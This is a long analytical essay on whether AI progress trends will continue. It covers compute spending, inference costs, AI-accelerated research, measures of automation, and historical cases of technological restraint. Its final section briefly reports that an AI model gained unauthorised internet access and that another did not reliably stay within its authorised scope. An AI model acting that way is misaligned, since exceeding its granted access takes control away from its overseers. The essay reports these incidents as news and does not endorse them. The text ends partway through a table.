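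### Capital spending and revenue

Capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year. It reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, within 1% of what Epoch AI had projected from that trend. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extends the trend to $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch expected capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

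Revenue has grown even faster, from a much lower base. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in one quarter. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 and had $4.5 billion in revenue. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, but its annualised revenue had reportedly approached $45 billion by May. Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. That seems right for the leading developers, but Anthropic's case is weaker evidence about the companies that borrow to build for them.

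The size of the market is a more serious limit. The LessWrong post *Trends in economic inputs to AI* estimates that assistants for programmers and lawyers could earn little more than $100 billion a year (5 million professionals at $20,000 each) unless they become truly autonomous. If models don't improve and Anthropic keeps growing at the rate it has been, these markets should visibly fill up between 2026 and 2028. OpenAI describes a cycle in which compute brings in revenue that pays for more compute. This cycle would then make a slowdown worse, because weaker models would bring in less money for the next ones.

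The present pace could not last long, even with full order books. Once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Spending that started at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of 2026 world output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

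But compute can grow even if spending doesn't. Epoch estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Suppose the world's stock of compute triples in 2027, and spending then stays flat while each dollar buys 30% more compute every year. Compute growth would slow over several years rather than stop suddenly. Leaving aside worn-out chips, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in 2028, 1.6-fold in 2029, 1.5-fold in 2030 and about 1.4-fold in each of the next two years.

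### The cost of running models

Ord worries that completing longer tasks on a test may be enormously expensive, because companies pay for inference every time someone uses a model. Epoch's figures seem to directly counter this concern, since the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

Both can be right, because Ord is concerned with the newest capabilities and Epoch measures the cost of existing ones. Suppose a person does a task for $400 and the first model that can do it costs $4,000. If the price falls ninefold a year, the model costs about $444 after one year and $49 after two. High inference costs would then delay automation of that task by a little over a year. If the first model cost $40,000, the delay would be about two years. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a task is affordable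 to automate because a model can do it in a test. It is a reason to expect a lasting slowdown only if the initial cost of new capabilities keeps rising, or if prices stop falling so quickly.

A shortage of chips could slow the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them. The hourly price of renting an AI chip has risen by about 30% in 2026, which is small compared with a ninefold fall in prices. A shortage probably affects the trend more by forcing companies to choose between serving customers and training new models.

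### What a slowdown in compute would do

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms become three times as efficient, and the time horizon doubles every four months. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If compute growth falls to 1.4-fold, roughly what flat spending would lead to, effective compute grows 4.2-fold. If task length keeps the same relation to effective compute, then

new doubling time = 4 months × ln(15) / ln(4.2) ≈ 7.5 months

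If compute growth dropped from fivefold to 1.4-fold, the doubling time would be less than twice as long, because algorithms would keep improving at the same rate.

That last assumption is doubtful. Only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments, according to an Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If researchers need ever more experiments to find better algorithms, a shortage of compute slows algorithmic progress too. In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year, both growth rates would fall to 21% of their previous level, measured in natural logarithms (0.34 against 1.61 for compute). Algorithms would then become only 1.26 times as efficient each year, and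 the horizon would take 19 months to double.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues consider an intermediate case, in which human researchers count for about two-thirds of research input and their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. The table shows the results of all three assumptions from the same starting point.

| Yearly growth of compute | Algorithms improve regardless | Algorithms need compute and researchers | Algorithms need compute only |
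|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2.5-fold | 5.4 months | 6.3 months | 7 months |
| 1.4-fold | 7.5 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| None | 10 months | 27 months | no steady doubling |

The choice of assumption hardly matters while compute still grows 2.5-fold a year, because even the worst case only returns the trend to its pace before 2024. It matters a great deal if investors stop increasing their spending. The last two columns describe the long run. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to adjust within months while inputs grow quickly, and to take somewhat longer once that growth slows, so the first year of a slowdown would look better than the table shows.

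The same arithmetic applies to Whitfill and colleagues' forecast that the slowdown would delay one-month tasks by four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at 80%. A goal three doublings past the start of the slowdown takes one year at the old pace and almost five years at a doubling time of 19 months. A goal six doublings past it takes two years at the old pace and nine and a half at the slower one. The delay grows with the number of doublings a goal requires, and doing a task more reliably requires more doublings.

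The starting figures are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for all stages of training combined. If algorithms improve regardless of compute, the doubling time after the slowdown is 11 months with the lowest estimate and 6 months with the highest, instead of 7.5. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so their estimates also include the effects of better data and any errors in the estimates of compute.

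The four-month doubling time may be partly temporary. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute. At that rate, 15-fold growth in effective compute a year should double the horizon only about every seven months. A boost from reinforcement learning could explain the faster pace. If that boost is ending, the same slowdown would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to about 13, even if algorithms improved regardless of compute.

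### Research done by AI

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post by a METR researcher, warns against extending the trend much beyond tasks that take a month, because progress could either slow down or speed up. Compute may run short around 2030, but AI systems may also be doing much of AI research by then, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out.

Cunningham and colleagues examine when AI research could speed itself up without any growth in human staff or compute. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and more research yields better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

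return to research × research gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which makes the last term 6.5. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

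The actual figure comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the three terms multiply to about 0.6. A 10% improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further 6%, then 3.6% and so on, for a total of about 25%. Feedback of that strength makes progress considerably faster but dies out unless people keep adding compute or researchers.

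This result could easily change. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold while research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4% per point.

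That difference might explain much of the disagreement with Naam, who thinks the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate implies a factor of only 1.7. But if AI makes researchers just 1.4 times as productive, the same formula gives about 7, which is within Naam's range.

The companies' own measures suggest the feedback is getting stronger. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI found that its researchers' use of these agents, valued at market prices,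 was doubling roughly every month.

Most of these figures measure activity rather than discoveries. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making models better eight times as fast. The 100-fold increase in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute also started from at most 1%, since no share can exceed 100%. Naam argues that if AI were already speeding up research substantially, results should show it, and he finds no acceleration in OpenAI's data on its own research tasks.

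METR's study of Anthropic found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and METR did not attribute this to faster growth in training compute. The evidence therefore probably favours a real acceleration at one company, but it does not yet suggest that the acceleration could continue without more compute. Naam's reading is still a good reason not to infer acceleration from lines of code.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could be brief. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by a factor of 1.8, and even making it free would only halve the total. They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as speeding up existing code, and less with designing new kinds of models. In a METR study from August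 2025, the median superforecaster put the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029 at 8%, and the median expert put it at 20%.

### Limits that slow, halt or reverse growth

Memory shortages, slow grid connections and the leading companies' limited share of the world's chips would all slow the trend. None of them sets a fixed limit on compute, since manufacturers can add factories and power plants, and chips improve even when budgets stay flat. The most predictable slowdown comes when the leading companies' compute can no longer grow faster than the world's chip supply, perhaps around 2030. This alone would lengthen a four-month doubling time to five to seven months.

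For progress to halt altogether, compute would have to stop growing and researchers would have to be unable to improve algorithms without more of it. AI systems that could do research without many experiments would make algorithmic progress less dependent on compute, but they would still need chips to run on. A shortage of data would probably halt progress only in particular fields. The most plausible cause of a general halt is that investors withdraw after disappointing revenue, because their money pays for every other input.

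Axios reports that sceptics fear AI progress could stall and set off a global financial meltdown. The St. Louis Fed estimates that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. That was more than investment in information technology contributed at the height of the dot-com boom. A crash would therefore also hurt many of the customers whose payments support AI companies.

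People would probably still have access to the models they already use. Once an owner has paid $38 billion for a data centre that costs $0.9 billion a year to run, it is worth running even at much lower prices, and anyone who bought it out of bankruptcy could rent out the chips cheaply. In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and spent about $2.7 billion on running its models and $4.1 billion on training them. A company in that position could stop training, dismiss many of its staff and keep serving customers.

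Use of AI could fall later if nobody replaced worn-out chips. If chips last five years, the stock would shrink each year by about a fifth of its original size. But if better software made each chip 1.5 times as productive in the first year, the remaining chips could do 20% more work than the full stock did before. A crash could reverse automation only if it lasted for years and also ended most of the research that makes models cheaper to run.

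## Whether growing capability turns into automation at a steady rate

AI systems can keep improving without taking over any more work, because employers decide what to hand over. In the two decades before large language models, the kinds of jobs that machines took over in the United States hardly changed, but the evidence on how fast they took them over is much weaker. Since then, capability has grown faster than most measures of use, and it is not yet clear whether use will catch up.

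### Twenty years of job ratings

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for signs that an automation revolution had begun. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists hundreds of features of each occupation, including how automated it is. They collected 1,505 expert reports on the automation of 832 job types between 1999 and 2019, and tested how well other facts about a job predicted its automation rating.

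Scholl and Hanson found that pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation in the ratings. A set of 25 ordinary job features explained about 55%, and the first group added little once these were included. The strongest predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, and another was how important it is to repeat the same tasks.

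Scholl and Hanson found that the same job features predicted automation in 1999 and 2019. Those features should have changed if deep learning had begun to automate new kinds of work. They also found that jobs that became more automated did not, on average, gain or lose pay or workers. In May 2025, Hanson added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on Overcoming Bias, reporting that five more years of data don't change the results much.

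This is good evidence for a stable pattern but not for a stable rate. The 55% describes differences between jobs. If every job's rating had risen by one point, the same features would still have predicted which jobs were most automated. Scholl and Hanson also found no significant change in the average rating over twenty years, which taken literally means a rate of zero. But Jones and Tonetti's estimated hazard of 1.7% a year would mean that machines took over 29% of people's remaining tasks over the same period.

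The average rating most likely stayed flat because people changed how they use the word "automated". A rater in 1999 might have called an office with email and spreadsheets highly automated, while a rater in 2019 would have thought it ordinary. In Overcoming Bias' *Automation*, Hanson concedes that if standards drifted, automation may have increased greatly. Another of his results makes drift more plausible. Job features became more suitable for automation over the period, by enough to raise the average rating by about a third of a standard deviation, but the ratings did not rise significantly. Either employers left a growing amount of suitable work to people, or raters came to expect more automation before giving a high rating.

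The ratings are also sparse, at fewer than two per job. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) explain that each release of O*NET updates about a hundred occupations and carries over older ratings for the other eight hundred. By 2019 it had rated most occupations only twice, so a change that began in 2015 would barely show. Sampson was surprised to find that more automated jobs tended to have smaller increases or larger decreases in automation afterwards. Noisy ratings would produce this result by themselves, because a job rated too high once will usually be rated lower the next time.

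Job counts don't show a break in these years either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compared job growth before and after about 2008 in the occupations that writers on automation had called most at risk. It found little support for a general acceleration of job losses, though job counts are only indirect evidence of realised automation.

### Counting firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys firms about their use of AI. Until autumn 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and the share that did rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the think tank EIG. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, which includes writing advertisements and organising tax records, and the share was 17.3%. Joining the two series would show a seven-point rise in two months that came from the change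 in wording.

Within each series, growth was slower. On the old question, the share doubled about every 18 months. On the new one, it reached 19.8% by 3 May 2026 (Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*), which would mean doubling about every two and a half years. Yet growth rose from about three percentage points a year to five. Both comparisons are weak because the new question counts easier kinds of use. The readings are also noisy. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes the rate as hovering between 17% and 20% from December to May. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that growth on the old question had already slowed in the second quarter of 2025.

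A bigger problem for measuring automation is that a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot or software answers all its customers. The survey measures how widely AI has spread, which is a precondition for realised automation, but not how much work has been automated. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a more detailed supplement to the survey, found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, and that the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 32% when larger employers count for more. Asking workers instead of firms gives a higher figure still. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

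McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, covers larger firms and more advanced systems. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. This again measures how widely AI has spread. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit doesn't measure any of the three kinds of rate, because a firm can automate a task and pass the savings on to its customers. A yes-or-no question also can't show whether the effect is growing. Still, the economist Nick Bloom describes a similar result in a press release by the freelance platform Upwork (2026). In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, most firms reported little measurable impact from AI so far. The productivity J-curve predicts a delay before gains appear, so these answers don't tell us whether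 a large effect is coming.

### More code, fewer extra releases

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang get closer to measuring realised automation by looking at what programmers produce. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Coding activity is the closest of these measures to realised automation, although people may be producing code that nobody needs. Releases and downloads measure what the automation achieves.

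Weak links could account for the difference. Suppose that writing code took 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast. If nothing else sped up, each release would take 77% as long as before, so the team could put out 30% more releases. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. This is an illustration, since the 2.8 comes from a 180% increase in activity, which is the top of the range, and more activity isn't the same as faster work. But it shows how one task can be automated quickly while output grows slowly, as Narayanan says is happening in software teams.

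A simpler explanation for why downloads haven't kept pace with the number of apps is that users have limited time and attention, so a third more apps need not lead to more app use. If users' time is the limit, even complete automation of programming would add less value than the growth in code suggests.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index to measure how much paid freelance work AI agents can do. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had completed, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Three evaluators judge each result by majority vote and agree 94.4% of the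 time, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. It estimates the share of work in one part of the economy that could be automated, not the share that has been, since no client has handed these projects over to AI.

The best agent passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The record rose to 15.8% by July 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in the ranking of 10 November (Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*). The score has therefore doubled about every three months, and the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's two creators, gives the same pace. At that pace the score would reach 100% around March 2027. It cannot go higher, so the doubling must end soon however AI develops.

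The rate was not very steady even over this one year. Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9%, and the second-best model in November scored 21.3%. Without Fable 5.2, the record would have taken eight to ten months to double after July. The starting point is also uncertain, because 2.5% of 240 projects is only six. Chance alone could put the average doubling time between a little over two months and a little over four.

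Some of the improvement came from a better test setup. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that by July agents could operate professional software on a full desktop, with up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised drafts until they were good enough or the budget ran out. The budget for each project also rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Employers can use the same methods, so it makes sense to include them, but the scores don't show how much of the gain came from better models. An agent that needed its whole $150 budget would save a client only $50 on a $200 project.

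These results also weaken the link between time horizons and automation. Agents' success rate rose slightly with the time a project took people. The models could not transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but they finished some artwork in minutes that would take a person hours. In the MIT study, too, success barely changed with task length. If difficulty depends so little on length in this market, a doubling of METR's time horizon doesn't imply any particular increase in the share of work that can be automated.

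An AI system that scored high on the index would still be far from able to automate whole professions, because the index excludes physical work and anything that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness, but consider its tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation.

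### What happened to freelancers

Because the projects come from Upwork, we can compare these scores with what clients there did. Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers through almost 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the job categories most exposed to language models. Education, past ratings and other signs of skill became 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, and price became more useful.

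The 7% fall is best compared with the index scores published by March 2026, when the data end, not with the later score of 41.3%. None of those earlier scores exceeded 4.2%, so demand in the exposed categories had fallen by more than the share of projects that AI could finish alone, though the two figures cover different mixes of work. The automatable share is not a strict upper limit on how much AI affects demand for people, because clients can use a chatbot for part of a job or accept a worse result that is nearly free.

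More recent reports are mixed. PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* found that 45% of digital freelancers had more work than a year earlier and 15% had less, while 28.7% had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. Upwork reports that freelancers started 90% more contracts in generative AI and creative production than a year earlier but earned 13% less on each, which implies total earnings from this work rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, finds that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from the impression that AI creates work, and growth in AI-related contracts can hide losses elsewhere.

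### A share without a fixed denominator

More than a third of the digital freelancers in the PYMNTS report said clients had asked them to fix or finish work produced by AI. Hardly anyone did this work five years ago. Such new tasks make the share of automated tasks harder to define, because AI adds tasks to the total while automating others.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *New Frontiers*, measured how much new work has appeared since 1940 by comparing successive editions of an index that Census staff use to classify the jobs people report. The index lists about 30,000 occupational titles, and staff add one when enough people report a job that was previously unseen or uncommon. For example, they added "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. Autor and colleagues concluded that most current employment is in specialties introduced after 1940.

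Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and machines do 50 of them. Over a decade, machines take over ten of the 50 that people do, which raises their share of the original list to 60%. If people also start doing ten new tasks, machines do 60 of 110, or about 55%. With twenty new tasks, the machines' share remains 50%. In every case, machines have taken over a fifth of people's old tasks. The hazard on a fixed list can therefore stay constant for decades while the automated share of all work doesn't change. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by using a fixed list from 1950, but their figures gradually stop describing the work people do.

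The measured amount of new work depends on how finely the index divides jobs. A solar electrician is still an electrician, as Autor and colleagues point out, and does much of what an electrician did in 1940. A job with a new title may therefore involve only one or two new tasks. The index can also undercount new work, since jobs can keep their titles while their content changes. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020) found that changes within occupations account for most of the change in people's work.

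When machines take over work, new work for people doesn't always replace it. Autor and colleagues used patents to separate inventions that improve what an occupation produces from inventions that do its workers' tasks. The first kind led to new job titles and more employment, while the second reduced employment. Their results suggest that employment losses from automation have grown since about 1980 while gains from the other inventions have not, though they caution that their measures can't settle this. AI might also do some new tasks as soon as they arise. If a second AI agent checks and corrects the first one's work, as in the Remote Labor Index, fixing AI's mistakes won't remain a human job for long.

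### A lag, or a slower course of its own

The gap between capability and use may be a lag. Firms need time to buy tools, change their software and learn what works, so today's use may reflect what AI could do a year or two ago. If so, the recent jump in capability will produce a similar jump in automation once firms have caught up.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) provides some support for a short lag. Tsyvinski combined 34.8 million job postings with weekly data on AI agent use, and measured a firm's exposure by how closely its share price moved with that use. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, which made agents considerably more capable, firms with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.7% lower growth in job postings over six months. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Tsyvinski found no such effect for AI use in general after accounting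 for agents. Employers may therefore react within months when AI becomes able to finish tasks by itself. However, investors may have marked down firms that were going to hire less anyway, and job postings don't directly measure how many tasks are automated.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead think that use grows at its own, slower pace, so better models would widen the gap between capability and use without making organisations change any faster. The flat profit figures and the small rise in software releases fit this view, but they would also fit the first years of a long lag.

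The table shows why these are hard to tell apart early on. Its assumptions are that the automatable share doubles each year until it reaches 80%, and that use starts at 5%.

| Year | Automatable share | Use with a two-year lag | Use that grows by 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 11% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 14% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 17% |

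After one year the two forecasts differ by two points, which is less than the Census Bureau's rate varied over six months. By the third year one forecast is almost three times the other. Realised automation grows at a different rate from capability that year in both forecasts, so a steady capability trend doesn't guarantee steady automation.

Part of the apparent gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for may come from the tests. If tests favour tidy, self-contained tasks, their scores overstate how much work AI can automate, and firms may already be using AI for much of what it can do well. Researchers could check this by giving AI agents a random sample of a firm's real work, including its unclear instructions and half-finished files.

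To tell whether automation is following capability after a delay or advancing more slowly, researchers would need to know when AI first did each task on a fixed list acceptably at a lower cost than a person, and when half of employers had handed that task to AI. If the interval stayed at around two years, or shrank, automation would be following capability. If it kept growing as models improved faster, the rate of automation would depend on organisations instead. New firms would be a useful comparison because they have no old routines to replace. If they automated far more than established competitors with the same tools, the obstacle would be reorganisation, and automation could speed up as the new firms took over the market.

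The earliest evidence should come from freelance platforms, where a client can switch to AI for the next project without reorganising anything. AI does best on sound effects, logos and report writing, and worst on projects such as building plans, where many files have to be consistent with each other. If the lag between capability and automation is short, clients should give AI much of the first kind of work during 2027 and little of the second. Contract counts alone won't show this, because lower prices may lead clients to order more. The platforms would also have to record whether a person or AI did the work.

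## Whether regulation or deliberate restraint can halt or reverse progress

Employers can decide not to use AI, but governments and AI companies could also stop developing it. Barnett and colleagues expect that to fail. By their rule, people can forgo a technology only if a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, or if the technology's advantages take decades to arrive. The rule still allows for delay, and a long delay would break a steady trend.

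Restrictions have sometimes delayed the spread of a technology for a very long time. China kept silk-making from reaching Europe for more than five centuries after its silk cloth began arriving there, although anyone who learned the secret could have made a fortune. But Barnett and colleagues point out that when Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, smugglers took the designs abroad anyway.

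### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the clearest case of a working technology that rich countries stopped expanding. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders, many of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three in April 2023. Nuclear plants produced about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and about 9% three decades later. Barnett and colleagues attribute this to the availability of coal, oil, gas and hydropower.

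Whether nuclear power stalled because of restraint depends on why reactors became so expensive. Arnulf Grubler (2010) studied the French programme, which had standard designs, central planning and stable rules, and found that construction costs still roughly tripled after adjusting for inflation. If reactors get more expensive even under favourable conditions, the technology might have stalled without any opponents. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) studied 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. They found that costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose much less in many other countries, and fell in some, including South Korea. Grubler and two co-authors replied that these figures leave out interest during construction, which is a large cost when a reactor takes ten years to build, and that early demonstration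 reactors distort the comparison.

Lovering's comparison between countries is hard to explain away completely. If the technology alone determined the cost of nuclear power, costs in the United States and South Korea should have been more similar. Politics, regulation and how utilities organised construction probably made much of the difference. France and Germany are similarly rich and could buy the same fuels, yet France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and Germany gets none. The two neighbours have remained far apart for fifty years, which seems hard to reconcile with Barnett and colleagues' claim that humanity develops technologies in roughly the same way whatever it chooses.

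Countries that stopped building nuclear reactors also became worse at building them. The French utility EDF began work on a reactor at Flamanville in 2007, after a long gap in construction, and planned to finish in 2012. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, at about four times the original budget. An official French inquiry blamed the delays and cost overruns partly on a general loss of skills. The industry had lost many of its experienced welders and project managers, even though it still had the plans and understood the physics.

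### Cloning, encryption and nuclear weapons

Human cloning is the closest example of a technology that the whole world has chosen not to use. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by early 2018, but nobody has credibly reported cloning a person, and dozens of countries ban it. Barnett and colleagues call this an apparent counterexample. They reply that human cloning would take decades to bring a competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

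But a generation is a long time in AI forecasting. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a 25-year delay lasts as long as 75 doublings.

Strong encryption fits the rule much better. The American government treated it as a munition, restricted its export, and in 1993 proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials with the right keys decrypt calls. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. The government gave up on Clipper within a few years and lifted most of the export restrictions in 2000. Until then, the restrictions did lead American companies to sell foreigners web browsers with deliberately weak encryption.

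Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the real test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful. Several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade, and more than sixty years later nine do. South Africa built six and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Restraint did not prevent nuclear weapons from being built, but it greatly limited the number of weapons and the number of countries that have them.

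### Whether the rule could fail

The rule would be refuted if capable states left a technology alone for decades even though it offered quick, decisive advantages and had no good substitute. Nuclear weapons arguably come close, because dozens of countries could have built them. A defender can reply that many of those countries relied on an ally's weapons as a substitute. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but a defender can say that it already had nuclear ones. Both replies may be true, but defenders who look for a substitute only after learning that a country held back will nearly always find one, as Drago complained.

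The AI researcher Katja Grace listed further cases in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including geoengineering, gene drives and genetic changes to people. American regulators also blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a common and sometimes deadly bacterium, from the 1970s until the 2000s. Those vaccines might have saved many lives, and antibiotics were only a partial substitute. This case refutes the broad claim that people always build what is useful, but not the narrower claim about competitive advantage, because the vaccines wouldn't have helped one country defeat another. Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is because technologies that nobody built are easy to overlook.

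Restraint may instead depend on how hard a technology is to copy and conceal, a rule that fits the four main cases about equally well. Anyone can copy encryption software for free, whereas a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, and a power station is impossible to hide. Four cases are too few to show which rule is right, and this one gives a more mixed prediction for AI. Nobody can recall a published model, but the data centres that train new frontier models are too large to hide.

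AI also has a substitute, since people already do most of the work it would take over. Barnett and colleagues would answer that people are too expensive and too few. The argument then depends on how large AI's advantage over people turns out to be, and the same question arose with coal and uranium and their substitutes.

### When competition leaves little choice

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that economic and military competition filters the technologies societies choose. Societies that choose badly lose ground to rivals, then copy them or come under their control. In his account, a laboratory or a government has many options in a given year, but competition removes most of them over centuries and across a whole system of states.

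After the early seventeenth century, Japan's rulers made far fewer guns than they could have. They could do so safely because they had ended their civil wars and had little contact with foreign powers. Military competition eventually ended this restraint, but only after more than two centuries without a serious threat. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

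On this account, AI is hard to resist when rivals are close behind and an advantage arrives quickly. Both seem to be true at present. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the leading American companies are at most a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to a proposal summarised by Fudan University, a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint, verified one, because the laboratory would fall behind without making the world safer. But Dafoe's filter applies only when competitors can't make binding agreements. Most of the leading companies are American, so one legislature could bind most of them at once. China would then be the main remaining source of competitive pressure, and that pressure would be weaker the further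 behind China was.

### What AI companies paused in 2026

Events in 2026 directly tested whether regulation or restraint could slow AI progress, because the companies that competition should have driven forward began asking for limits. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics replied that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could in theory stop themselves.

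Deliberate restraint has halted some AI development for short periods. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained unauthorised internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned October release, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November, OpenAI had released the model's successors, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2.

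Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the lost time, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are to follow.

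| Measure | What it stopped | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | Training of its most capable models | Less than two weeks | Training resumed on 1 October |
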